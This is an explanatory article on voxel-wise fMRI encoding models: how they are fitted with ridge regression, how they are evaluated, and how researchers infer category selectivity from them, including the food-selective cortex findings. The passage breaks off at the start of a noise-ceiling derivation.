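# Voxel-wise fMRI encoding models and nonlinear mappings: how far an encoder can stand in for a brain region

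## What is a voxel-wise encoding model?

A voxel-wise encoding model is a statistical model that takes a numerical description of a stimulus, such as a photograph or a spoken story, and predicts how strongly each voxel in a person's brain will respond to it. A voxel is a small piece of tissue that the brain scanner can tell apart from its neighbors, and the model makes a separate prediction for each one. Neuroscientists fit these models mainly to learn which stimuli or features raise the response of a part of the brain. But a fitted model can also make predictions for any image, including those nobody saw in the scanner, and some researchers now use it to run experiments that would be slow or impossible to run on the person. Whether the model can stand in for the person in these experiments depends a good deal on how the researchers built it, starting with the measurements.

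### What the scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, nearby blood vessels bring in more oxygen than the tissue uses. Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood differ magnetically, so the scanner's reading rises. This is the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The scanner records it on a grid of small boxes called voxels, each typically one to three millimetres wide. A voxel contains many thousands of neurons, so its response is an average over neurons that may respond to quite different stimuli.

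The signal is also slow. The response to a picture shown for one second takes several seconds to peak and longer to die away. Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, modelled it over a window from 1 to 16 seconds after the picture came on. In their experiment a new picture arrived every four seconds, so the responses overlapped. To separate overlapping responses, researchers estimate the typical shape of the response in each voxel, then calculate how large a copy of that shape each picture contributed. This gives one number per picture per voxel. Films have no separate events, so *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) combined stimulus features at lags of 2, 4 and 6 seconds and used regression to weight the lags.

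Researchers then group voxels into regions of interest. The early visual areas V1, V2 and V3 are at the back of the head, and neighbouring voxels there respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Researchers can find the borders of these areas by showing sweeping bars and rotating wedges on a screen. Further forward, some regions respond more to one category than to others. The best known are the fusiform face area on the underside of the temporal lobe, the parahippocampal place area, which prefers scenes and buildings, and the extrastriate body area. Their exact position differs from person to person, so researchers find them with a separate "localiser" scan. They show faces, bodies, places, objects and written characters in turn, and define a person's face region as the voxels that respond reliably more to faces than to the rest. But a voxel that responds more to faces than to cars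 and corridors may be responding to faces themselves, or to something that faces have and cars and corridors lack. With an encoding model, a researcher can test many such possibilities on the same data.

### From image to features to voxel

Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, describe the model as a chain of three spaces. An image is a point in the first, with one axis per pixel. A fixed transformation carries it to a point in a feature space, where each axis measures something about the image, say the amount of vertical stripe in the upper left or the presence of an animal. A second transformation, the mapping, carries that point to a pattern of voxel responses. For voxel *v* and image *s* the prediction is

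$$\hat{y}_v(s) = c_v + \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_{vj}\, f_j(s)$$

where the $f_j$ are the $p$ features, the $w_{vj}$ are that voxel's weights and $c_v$ is a constant. The features are the same for every voxel and the researcher settles them beforehand. Only the weights and the constant come from the brain data.

This is called a linear model because its prediction is linear in the features, though the prediction is usually a highly nonlinear function of the image. Kay and colleagues, for example, started with Gabor wavelets, which are small patches of stripes that fade out at the edges, each with its own position, size, orientation and stripe width. Multiplying an image by a wavelet pixel by pixel and summing gives an output that is linear in the image. But this output depends on exactly where the image's stripes fall, and it flips sign if they shift by half a period, so that light and dark trade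 places. Neurons in V1 commonly respond to stripes of the right orientation wherever they fall within a small window. Kay and colleagues therefore took two wavelets a quarter of a period apart, with outputs $a$ and $b$, and used $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ as the feature. This quantity, the contrast energy, stays about the same when the stripes shift. A weighted sum of contrast energies predicted V1 voxels well, while a weighted sum of the raw outputs fitted very poorly.

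Naselaris and colleagues argue for keeping the last step a weighted sum because, if a region really represents a set of features, the relation between those features and its activity should be as simple as possible. A powerful enough nonlinear classifier could tell faces from houses using retinal activity alone, since the information is all there in some form, yet nobody believes that the retina represents faces. The classifier would be doing the work that several stages of visual cortex normally do. Encoding models face the same problem. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, point out that a nonlinear regression could predict a region's response to the meaning of a picture from its pixels, even though pixels do not represent meaning explicitly. Linear fits also need less data and less computing. As of 2011, Naselaris and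 colleagues knew of no published fMRI encoding model that used a nonlinear mapping, though researchers have since tried them.

### Fitting the weights

The features of the $n$ training images form a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, and one voxel's $n$ responses form a vector $y_v$, both with means subtracted so that the constant drops out. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimize the squared error on these images. But there are usually more features than images. Kay and colleagues had 2,730 free parameters per voxel in their final model and 1,750 images to estimate them, and the encoder for films had roughly 78,000 features. When $p$ is larger than $n$, infinitely many sets of weights give the same smallest error, and most of them reproduce the noise in the training responses and predict new images badly.

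Ridge regression, the usual remedy, adds a cost for large weights:

$$\hat{w}_v = \arg\min_{w}\; \lVert y_v - Xw \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_v \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives an exact solution,

$$\hat{w}_v = (X^\top X + \lambda_v I)^{-1} X^\top y_v$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda_v$, the penalty, is a positive number. To see what the penalty does, consider the directions in feature space along which the training images vary. If the images vary a lot along some direction, the matrix $X^\top X$ has a large eigenvalue $\sigma$ there, and a small one if they hardly vary. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight along each direction by $\sigma/(\sigma+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10$, a direction with $\sigma = 1000$ keeps 99% of its weight and a direction with $\sigma = 1$ keeps 9%. The model thus relies on the differences between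 images that the training set covered well, and largely ignores the rest. This is sensible when the new images resemble the old ones. It also means that the weights reflect the choice of stimuli as well as the voxel.

The solution is also practical to compute for a typical dataset of about 100,000 voxels, because the slowest part of the calculation involves only $X$ and can be done once and reused for every voxel. An equivalent form inverts an $n \times n$ matrix instead of a $p \times p$ one, so the computing time depends much more on the number of images than on the number of features.

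A penalty that is too small lets the model fit noise, and one that is too large flattens its predictions towards the mean. Researchers can't know the right value in advance, so they usually choose it by cross-validation. They set aside part of the training images, fit the weights on the rest with each of a range of penalties, and measure how well each fitted model predicts responses to the set-aside images. They repeat this with other parts set aside, then refit on all the training images with the best penalty. Because some voxels are noisier than others, researchers often choose a penalty for each voxel separately. For the film encoder, they chose each voxel's penalty from 15 values between 1 and 10 billion. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) used a simpler method, with one penalty per participant, chosen for the best average performance over all voxels.

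The fitted model then faces a test set, stimuli that played no part in setting either the weights or the penalty. Researchers compare the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ with the measured responses $y_i$ by one of two scores. Pearson's correlation, $r$, measures how well the two rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The other score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E}{T}$$

where $E$ adds up the squared gaps between prediction and measurement over all the test stimuli, and $T$ adds up the squared gaps between each measurement and the mean measurement. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Papers usually describe $R^2$ as the share of variance explained, but on a test set it can go below zero, which an actual share could not. The scores can disagree sharply. Suppose a model gets the pattern of a voxel's responses exactly right but makes every departure from the mean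 twice too large. Its $r$ is 1 and its $R^2$ is 0. Whoever wants to know which images a voxel prefers may not mind, whereas someone who wants the size of the response should.

The difference between correlation and squared error also matters when choosing the regularization penalty. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) reports its results as $r$ but chooses the penalty by mean squared error, because the penalty mainly sets the scale of the predictions, which does not affect $r$. In simulations, choosing by $r$ assigned the smallest available penalty to a substantial share of the reliable voxels, while choosing by squared error assigned it to none of them. Neither score accounts for noise in the test responses, which limits how well any model can perform. Estimates of that limit are called noise ceilings.

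### Kay and colleagues: picking out the picture

The experiment that made these models famous had two participants, both authors of the paper. Each lay in a 4-tesla scanner and viewed 1,750 grey-scale photographs of animals, buildings, food, people and other subjects twice each, and another 120 photographs 13 times each. Kay and colleagues used the first set to fit a model for every voxel in V1, V2 and V3. They controlled overfitting by stopping an iterative fit early, which shrinks the weights much as a ridge penalty does. They then tested whether the models could identify which of the 120 new photographs a person had been looking at.

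The researchers used the models to identify which of 120 photographs a participant had seen. The models predicted the pattern of activity across 500 voxels for each photograph, and the researchers chose the photograph whose predicted pattern correlated best with the measured one. This identified 110 of 120 photographs for one participant (92%) and 86 of 120 for the other (72%), compared with 0.8% by guessing. These rates came from activity averaged over 13 viewings; on single viewings, they were 51% and 32%. When the researchers enlarged the pool of candidates from 100 to 1,000, the first participant's rate fell only from 92% to 82%.

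To check that the models had learned more than which part of the screen each voxel responds to, Kay and colleagues fitted a version that kept the location and size of that area but dropped orientation and stripe width. By extrapolation, that version would fall to 10% correct at a pool of about 130,000 images, and the full model at about three billion. The models also stayed accurate over time for the first participant, identifying 99 of 120 new photographs two months later and 12 of 12 more than a year later.

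A model can score well on identification without predicting accurately. The prediction for the right photograph only has to be closer to the measured activity than the predictions for the wrong ones, and errors in single voxels average out over 500. Most of the 500 were in V1, where the Gabor features come from decades of physiology. Among the first participant's voxels with a strong signal, the model made significant predictions for 94% in V1 and 61% in V3, and it predicted V4, the next area along, poorly. A later reanalysis of the same data, which Naselaris and colleagues summarise, gave each voxel a second model with labels for the kind of scene as its features. The two models predicted about equally well overall, but the Gabor model did better in the early areas and the scene-label model did better in the higher ones.

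Identification is a form of decoding, which goes from brain activity to the stimulus, the reverse of encoding. Most decoding studies train a classifier to sort activity patterns into a few categories, such as faces and houses, and such a classifier cannot identify a category absent from its training. Kay and colleagues tried to extend the classifier approach to their new photographs. They found the training pattern most similar to the measured one, then chose the candidate photograph most like the image that had produced that pattern, and got at most 6% right. An encoding model can predict the response to any candidate, so it can also be used as a decoder. One strength of decoders is that researchers can compare their output directly with what a person reports or does. But Naselaris and colleagues point out that decoding one set of features perfectly from a region does not show how many other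 sets someone could decode from it. An encoding model that predicted all the variance not due to noise would leave nothing to explain, and they would count its features as a complete functional description of the region. The idea that an encoder can stand in for a region rests on this strong claim, which even in principle applies only to the stimuli on which someone has checked the predictions.

### Features from a deep network

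Gabor wavelet models stopped at V4 because nobody knew which features to specify next. In *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Güçlü and van Gerven (2014) instead used features learned by a convolutional network, a stack of layers in which each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the one below. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where in the image its pattern occurs. The network had five such layers, followed by three in which every unit draws on the whole layer below. It was trained to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 object categories, without any brain data.

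Güçlü and van Gerven used Kay and colleagues' data from one of the two participants, which covered 25,915 voxels, and kept the same division into 1,750 training and 120 test images. For every voxel they fitted a ridge model on each of the network's eight layers, picked the best layer by cross-validation within the training images, and scored the result on the test images. Predictions were significantly better than chance for about 13% of the voxels. Among those, the average best layer rose along the visual pathway, from 1.8 in V1 to 2.3 in V2, 3.0 in V4 and 4.9 in the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects. Early layers of such networks respond to edges and textures and later layers to parts of objects, so this order fits the long-standing view that the pathway builds complex features from simple ones.

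The evidence for the order is good, but it comes from one brain, and individual voxels vary widely around the averages. Accuracy fell from a median $r$ of 0.51 in V1 to 0.30 in V4 and the object region, and the voxels that preferred deep layers tended to have noisier signals. The new features clearly improved identification. Using early and late areas together, Güçlü and van Gerven picked out the right image from all 1,870 without an error. Using the late areas alone, they reached 55% accuracy with a pool of 120.

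The price was size. The third layer of their network consists of 512 feature maps, each 17 by 17, which makes 147,968 weights for a single voxel. The feature-weighted receptive field model cuts this down with an assumption about anatomy: a voxel looks at one patch of the visual field, and the patch is the same for every feature map. If $g_v$ is that patch, for instance a round Gaussian blob, the prediction becomes

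$$\hat{y}_v(s) = c_v + \sum_{k} w_{vk} \sum_{x,y} g_v(x,y)\, f_k(x,y;s)$$

with $f_k(x,y;s)$ the value of map $k$ at position $(x,y)$. For the layer above, that means 512 weights for *what* the voxel responds to and three numbers, a position and a width, for *where*. The form suits early areas especially well. It cannot represent a voxel that wants one feature on the left and a different one on the right.

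### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Most recent encoders learn from much more data. For *A massive 7T fMRI dataset*, Allen, Naselaris and Kay (2022) scanned eight people in 30 to 40 sessions each over about a year. They used voxels 1.8 millimetres wide and a 7-tesla magnet, whose stronger field gives a cleaner signal. In each trial, participants saw a colour photograph for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap, and pressed a button to show whether they had seen it earlier in the study. Each person saw between 9,209 and 10,000 different images, up to three times each. Together they saw 70,566 images in 213,000 trials. Taking into account both the number of trials and signal quality, Allen and colleagues estimate that the dataset is about 22 times the size of BOLD5000, the next largest of its kind.

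Researchers usually fit encoders on the roughly 9,000 images unique to each participant and test them on the 1,000 images common to all. Because not everybody finished all the sessions, only 515 of the common images were seen three times by all eight people. Every participant also did the localiser scan described above, so the dataset comes with face, body and place regions marked out for each brain. Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-nsd-fwrf* now provides a ready-trained network for each participant and each of 23 visual regions. Each network has a feature-weighted receptive field as its last step and uses features learned from the brain responses themselves.

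The dataset's properties affect every result based on it. The eight participants, aged 19 to 32, were the best of 14 candidates on measures such as signal strength and head movement, so scores from other people will tend to be lower. All the photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes from online photo sites that is widely used in computer vision. People are over-represented in it, and at least 90% of each participant's images contain two or more of the collection's 80 object categories. Faces therefore tend to appear with bodies, in rooms and streets, which makes it hard to tell from these data alone which of them a voxel responds to. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so a high held-out score shows only that an encoder can predict responses to more photographs of this sort. The same eight people later returned for a session of artificial images,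 which Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025) released as a harder test in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*.

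## How is a region's selectivity read from an encoding model?

A fitted encoder consists of weights and a rule that turns images into predicted responses. A claim such as "this region prefers faces" requires a further inference, which researchers can make in several ways. They can compare the region's response to faces with its response to other categories, read the weights, or measure how much of the explained variance depends on a given set of features. They can also run a very large collection of images through the encoder and look at those with the highest predicted responses. Each method can give a wrong answer, but usually for different reasons, so the more careful studies combine them.

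### Comparing categories

The simplest way to measure selectivity is with a localiser scan. For each voxel, researchers compute a t-statistic by dividing the difference between its average responses to faces and to the other categories by the standard error of that difference. Encoding models extend this to photographs containing many things. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, labelled the 1,000 shared images of the Natural Scenes Dataset by hand for location, content and viewing distance. They fitted a linear model with the labels as features, then tested for each voxel whether the weight for food exceeded the weights for everything else.

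A t-statistic grows with the number of images, so it measures confidence in a difference more than the size of it. For the size, Jain and colleagues used the index

$$s = \frac{P - N}{|P| + |N|}$$

where $P$ is the response to the preferred category and $N$ the largest response to any other. A voxel with a response of 2 to food and 1 to its next-best category scores 0.33.

A contrast can only rule out explanations that its comparison images cover. Food in photographs is often close to the camera, so a voxel that responds to anything within arm's reach could appear selective for food. Jain and colleagues therefore excluded images they had labelled as showing things within reach and, in a separate test, close-ups. They found the same regions. There can be many rival explanations to test. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* reports fMRI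 responses to 5,152 images in 40 conditions, which the researchers designed to separate faces and scenes from properties such as curvature, animacy and real-world size.

### Reading the weights

One way to read selectivity from a model with many features is to see which features have large weights. Jain and colleagues did this with COCO's 80 object labels. The voxels with the highest weights for cake, sandwich, pizza and broccoli lay inside the food regions they had already found by contrast. Weights and contrasts may not always agree this well. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that a weight reflects what a feature contributes given all the others in the model. The weight also depends on the regularization penalty.

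Suppose a set of photographs has two features, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Feature $f_1$ measures how much food is in the picture, $f_2$ measures how much tableware, and they correlate at 0.9. A voxel responds to food alone, without noise, so $y = f_1$. Least squares finds the right weights, 1 and 0. Ridge regression with a penalty equal to half the number of images solves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

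and gives $w_1 = 0.48$ and $w_2 = 0.31$. On a weight map, this voxel would seem to respond to food and, somewhat less, to tableware. The held-out score gives no warning, because the predictions still correlate with the responses at 0.98 as long as the test photographs resemble the training ones. The error only shows in pictures where the two features come apart. For a picture with an average amount of food and a lot of tableware ($f_1 = 0$, $f_2 = 1$), the encoder predicts 0.31 and the true response is 0. Going back to least squares is no cure, since with real, noisy data and features this correlated, its weights swing widely from one sample of images to the next.

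Cancellation can produce misleading weights even without a penalty. Suppose one feature counts all the faces in a picture, human and animal, and another counts only animal faces. A voxel that responds only to human faces has a response equal to the first count minus the second, so the weights are 1 and −1. Animal faces have no effect on the voxel, but reading the weights as selectivity implies that they suppress it. If human and animal faces occur independently, the count of animal faces doesn't correlate with the response. It still gets a large weight because it removes the animal faces from the total count.

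Haufe and colleagues (2014) made this argument about decoders in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one voxel carries a stimulus signal plus noise, and its neighbour carries only the same noise. The best linear decoder subtracts the neighbour, which thus gets as large a weight as the informative voxel. Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. Up to a scale factor, this turns each weight into the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the face example, if the numbers of human and animal faces both have variance 1, the calculation is

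$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the misleading −1 disappears. But the same operation turns the weights for food and tableware, 0.48 and 0.31, into 0.76 and 0.74, which is worse. Both features really do vary with the encoder's predictions. The correction removes weights that come from cancellation, but it cannot separate what drives a voxel from what usually accompanies it.

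Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe how a set of features that doesn't include faces might still accurately predict a voxel in a face region that responds only to faces, if the features together track the settings in which faces appear. A regularization penalty can also push the weight of an informative feature towards zero because other features already provide the same information.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas also warn against what Diedrichsen called the "feature fallacy", which is to take a model's success as evidence for its particular features. Suppose we replace $f_1$ and $f_2$ with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Every weighted sum of the old features is also a weighted sum of the new ones, with the same total squared weight, so ridge regression gives identical predictions. One set might have sensible names, such as "food" and "tableware", and the other none,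 but both fit the brain data equally well. Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore advise interpreting a model's accuracy rather than its weights. They add that one model's accuracy says little, because even a bad model with enough fitted parameters can explain a significant amount of variance. Researchers learn more from comparing several models.

### Dividing the explained variance

Variance partitioning is a comparison of this kind. Take two feature spaces, $A$ and $B$, and fit three encoders, one on $A$, one on $B$ and one on both. From their held-out scores, calculate

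$$U_A = R^2_{AB} - R^2_B, \qquad U_B = R^2_{AB} - R^2_A, \qquad S = R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{AB}$$

$U_A$ is the variance that only $A$ can explain, $U_B$ the variance that only $B$ can explain, and $S$ the variance that either could. For the food voxel, food alone explains all the variance, tableware alone explains 0.81 (the square of 0.9), and the two together explain 1. So 0.19 is unique to food, nothing is unique to tableware, and 0.81 is shared. This correctly identifies the voxel as selective for food, which the ridge weights did not. But the conclusion depends on only about a fifth of the variance. If noise made up half the voxel's variance, the part unique to food would fall below 0.1, and a researcher with few test images might miss it.

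Jain and colleagues used this method on the photographs they had not labelled by hand, comparing an encoder that used all 80 COCO labels with one that used only the 67 non-food labels. Adding the food labels improved held-out $R^2$ in many voxels on the underside of the brain, roughly where the contrast and the weights had indicated.

The formulas work well only if the joint encoder makes good use of both spaces, and ordinary ridge regression often prevents that because it applies one penalty to everything. Suppose $A$ is a handful of labels and $B$ is thousands of deep-network features. A penalty heavy enough to control $B$ also flattens the weights on $A$. The joint encoder can then score lower than $A$ alone, which makes $U_B$ negative. Banded ridge regression, which Dupré la Tour and colleagues used to select among feature spaces, gives each space its own penalty:

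$$\min_{w_A,\, w_B} \; \lVert y - X_A w_A - X_B w_B \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_A \lVert w_A \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_B \lVert w_B \rVert_2^2$$

Giving each feature space its own ridge penalty is the same as dividing the features of each space by the square root of its penalty and then running ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of 1. Cross-validation chooses the combination of penalties, which takes more computation than choosing a single penalty. If a space adds nothing, a very large penalty on it gives the best predictions and effectively removes it from the model.

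Variance partitioning cannot assign the variance shared by two feature spaces to either one, and it cannot attribute variance to a feature missing from the model. If a voxel responds to round outlines and no feature measures roundness, the model will attribute much of the voxel's response to plates of food.

### Ranking millions of images

A researcher can also read selectivity without examining the weights, by running a large collection of images through the encoder and inspecting those with the highest predicted responses. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, used this method to look for counterexamples to the well-known claims that the fusiform face area prefers faces, the parahippocampal place area places, and the extrastriate body area bodies. By "prefers" they meant that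 the images with the highest responses all belong to the category. A single non-face among the strongest images for the face area would count against the claim, and earlier experiments had tried only a few hundred images.

They scanned four people, who each saw 185 natural photographs at least 20 times over about ten hours, and averaged the responses over each region and over the participants. They tried 60 models as sources of features and chose ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained to classify photographs. The mapping was linear, much like that of the feature-weighted receptive field model. To avoid tuning on the data they were scoring, they chose the layer and penalties for each region using the same region in the other hemisphere.

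When Ratan Murty and colleagues fitted the encoders to three participants and tested them on new images in the fourth, predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.82 on average. An encoder that had only learned to separate faces from everything else could also score fairly high, so they compared the encoders with people. Ten professors who had published on these regions predicted the responses, and members of the public rated how face-like, body-like or scene-like each picture was. The professors' predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.77, and the public's ratings at 0.64. Within single categories, where knowing the category is no help, the correlations were 0.39 for the encoders, 0.23 for the professors and 0.12 for the public. So the encoders had picked up differences among faces, or among places, that experts did not know about, although much of the variation within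 categories remained unexplained.

The researchers then screened 3,450,194 images: about 1.28 million from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of object, 1.57 million from a collection of places and 0.6 million from a collection of faces. They checked the 5,000 images with the highest predictions for each region, and all of them belonged to the expected category, as did all 200 images sampled from the top 100,000. When they removed the face collection, the top 5,000 images for the face area still all contained faces, and the result for the place area also held without the place collection. Images synthesised to raise the predicted responses also belonged to the expected categories.

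Ratan Murty and colleagues tested whether the screen would confirm a region's selectivity simply because the region had been defined by its preference. They picked units in an artificial network that responded more to faces than to other categories in the localiser images, fitted an encoder to them with the same 185 photographs, and ran the screen. For these units, 85% of the top images were not faces. The screen can therefore expose a false claim of selectivity, provided that the encoder is accurate.

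Ratan Murty and colleagues planned to scan people viewing any counterexample that turned up, but none did, so no participant saw any of the screened images in a scanner. This plan would have caught an image that the encoder wrongly ranked high, but not a non-face that strongly drives the real face area and gets a low prediction. Only 25 of the 185 images used to fit the encoders showed faces, and the researchers expect the encoders to do poorly on line drawings, symbols and faces that are only implied by their context. For natural photographs, I think the result strongly supports the three claims, but it is much weaker evidence than 3.4 million measurements would be.

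Ratan Murty and colleagues also covered parts of each picture with thousands of random masks to see which parts raised the predicted responses. Eyes and noses raised them most for the face area, and side walls and perspective cues did so for the place area. They recommend testing such hypotheses on real brains.

A ranking also doesn't show why faces come out on top. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* describes networks fitted directly to the responses of category-selective regions. Some were trained without images of the region's preferred category, and most of these still responded most strongly to it. One explanation is that the region contains general-purpose filters that faces happen to drive more strongly than other things do. An image ranking would look the same if the region instead had a mechanism specialised for faces.

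### The discovery of food-selective cortex

Neuroscientists had proposed the face, place and body regions long before these encoders existed. Large-scale data also revealed selectivity for food, which earlier, targeted experiments had looked for and mostly missed. Downing and Kanwisher tested for a food-selective region in 1999 and rejected the idea because pictures of food textures drew no more response than similar-looking textures.

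In *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022) started without any hypothesis about categories. For each participant in the Natural Scenes Dataset, they arranged the responses as a matrix with one row per image and one column per voxel, then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate it as the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries. One gives the response of each of about 20 components to every image, and the other gives the amount of each component in every voxel. This allows a voxel to be a mixture of several neural populations. The algorithm had no information about what the images showed or where the voxels were.

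Khosla and colleagues found five components in four participants, publicly registered their predictions, and found the same five in the remaining four participants. Four of the components responded most to scenes, faces, text and bodies, as expected, and the fifth to food. Other researchers may have missed food because voxels mix the components. The food component correlated at 0.53 with ratings of how prominent food was in each image, but the average of the voxels richest in that component correlated at only 0.41. There was no such gap for faces.

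Most of the evidence against rival explanations came from measured responses. The component's correlation with food ratings was still 0.58 after the researchers removed the effects of colour, curvature and texture. Food in cool colours drew a larger response than other things in warm colours. Khosla and colleagues then fitted an encoder to the component, and it predicted responses to new images in new people at $r = 0.83$. When they ran the 1.2 million ImageNet images through it, the 1,000 with the highest predicted responses were all food, both in colour and in greyscale. The encoder also predicted a larger response to the food in Downing and Kanwisher's older texture pairs. The ImageNet and texture-pair results are predictions, and the texture-pair prediction disagrees with the only published measurement of those pairs.

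Jain and colleagues found food regions in the same dataset at about the same time, in two strips on either side of the face area, and so did a third group, Pennock and colleagues. Because all three analyses could be affected by peculiarities of that dataset, Jain and colleagues also scanned four new people. They showed them 82 greyscale pictures of food, cut out and pasted onto scrambled backgrounds, along with faces, bodies, houses and words. All four people had a food-selective region next to the face area, so food selectivity there does not require colour or a natural background.

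Later studies give mixed evidence that the component is selective for food. *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex* (Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher, 2024) tested it in six new people. Natural scenes containing food again drew a stronger response than other scenes, and showing them in greyscale made little difference. But when objects were cut out and shown on a white background, food drew no more response than non-food. Jain and colleagues had found a response to isolated food, but they compared it with faces, bodies, houses and words rather than other small objects, which could account for the difference. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* (Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) suggests why that comparison might matter. Foods that people pick up with their hands activated much the same places as tools when each was compared with animals.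 In lateral visual cortex, about 43% of the combined food and tool area was common to both. Some of the food response may therefore be a response to things one can grasp and use.

The data-driven analysis found a real and repeatable response that targeted studies had missed. The encoder's screen of 1.2 million photographs pointed firmly to food, but new scans with controlled pictures reopened the question. Researchers still disagree about what to call the response.

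### Automated labels

Khosla and colleagues interpreted their components by looking at the top images and checking them against ratings. Since 2025, several groups have used language and vision models for this work, which lets them label thousands of voxels or patterns but also makes it easy to lose track of which responses anybody measured.

*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) decomposes each region's responses into patterns by several methods, including sparse autoencoders, which describe each response with a few patterns from a large learned set. For each pattern, a language model proposes what the images with the strongest responses have in common. These proposals yield a dictionary of about 1,300 concepts, and a vision-language model checks which concepts apply to which images. A pattern's score for a concept is the share of its top images that show the concept,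 adjusted for rare concepts.

Wasserman and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding predicted responses to 120,000 images that no participant had seen. With measured responses alone, their best combination of methods matched an average of 105 concepts to a pattern with a score above 0.5. Adding predicted responses raised this to 250, and one of the methods, independent component analysis, went from 11 to 207. The final score is the average of a score on measured responses and one on predicted responses, so a pattern can pass the threshold with a measured score well below it. The measured score uses images held out of the matching step, but these still come from the existing scans. Some of the gain surely comes from having more images, but some may come from the encoder, whose predictions are cleaner than brain data and may follow nameable concepts more closely than the brain does. Wasserman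 and colleagues say the new patterns still need targeted experiments.

In *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex*, Grosbard, Geva and Yovel (2026) apply a method called MINE to single voxels. They fitted an encoder to 83,071 voxels from four participants of the Natural Scenes Dataset. Its features come from LLaVA, a model that handles both images and text, and represent each image as a list of vectors for small patches. For a given voxel and image, they find the 50 patches that contribute most to the prediction and translate them into words. A language model then condenses the words into a description of the voxel. Descriptions for three voxels in the face area mention uniforms, facial features and hair, and close-up animal faces.

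To check a description, Grosbard and colleagues used an image editor to add the feature to pictures that had drawn a weak response, or to remove it from pictures that had drawn a strong one. The predicted response moved in the expected direction, and adding the described features moved it more than adding features from random patches. Because the same encoder produced the description and predicted the responses to the edited pictures, this test shows only that the description is faithful to the encoder. If the encoder had learned to predict a face voxel partly from suits and ties, the edits would confirm suits and ties, and the summary of the face area does list business attire and uniforms next to faces. They write that their analysis is causal for the model but correlational for the brain.

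*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) addresses the confound. For each of 260 concepts, its system generates pictures of the concept and pictures of related things that often occur with it. For surfing, the related pictures might show a beach, a wave or a man fishing. The system also makes copies of the concept pictures with the concept removed but otherwise unchanged. A voxel scores well only if it responds more to the concept than to whichever alternative drives it most.

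Many earlier labels fail this test. Golbari and colleagues first chose regions with an existing method, which ranks voxels by their predicted response to pictures of a concept. In the one participant for whom they report the figure, 73% of the regions that responded to their concept did not respond specifically to it. One was the surfing region, which probably responds to water, people or body posture. When they chose voxels by specificity instead, 23% failed. These percentages depend on predicted responses, since nobody has scanned a person looking at the generated or edited pictures.

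Golbari and colleagues partly checked their regions' selectivity on measured data. They searched the Natural Scenes Dataset for photographs of each concept and its related alternatives, then compared the recorded responses. Responses to the concept exceeded those to its closest alternatives by an average of 0.71 in their regions and 0.27 in the earlier method's regions. Measured responses can be much weaker than predicted ones. Voxels chosen only for their high predicted response to generated pictures had an average predicted response of 2.76 to new generated pictures, but an average measured response of 0.70 to photographs of the same concepts. Generated pictures show a concept more clearly than everyday photographs do, so encoder error does not explain the whole gap. The check covers only concepts that occur often enough in the dataset, and it includes none of the edited pictures, which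 test most directly whether a region responds to the concept itself.

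## How well could any model predict a voxel?

A voxel responds a little differently each time a person sees the same photograph. An encoder that receives only the photograph cannot predict these differences, so even a perfect encoder scores below 1 on held-out data. The best score it can be expected to reach is called the noise ceiling. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) defines this as the expected score of the true model, the one that generated the responses, after unlimited training. The ceiling depends on the noise in the test data, not on the encoder being tested.

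A held-out score is hard to interpret without a noise ceiling, because an $R^2$ of 0.30 could come from an excellent encoder of a noisy voxel or a mediocre encoder of a clean one. Researchers therefore often divide the score by the ceiling to get a noise-normalised score. They can only estimate the ceiling, though, and different methods can give different estimates.

### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose that a voxel's response to image $i$ on presentation $t$ is

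$$y_{it} = \mu_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

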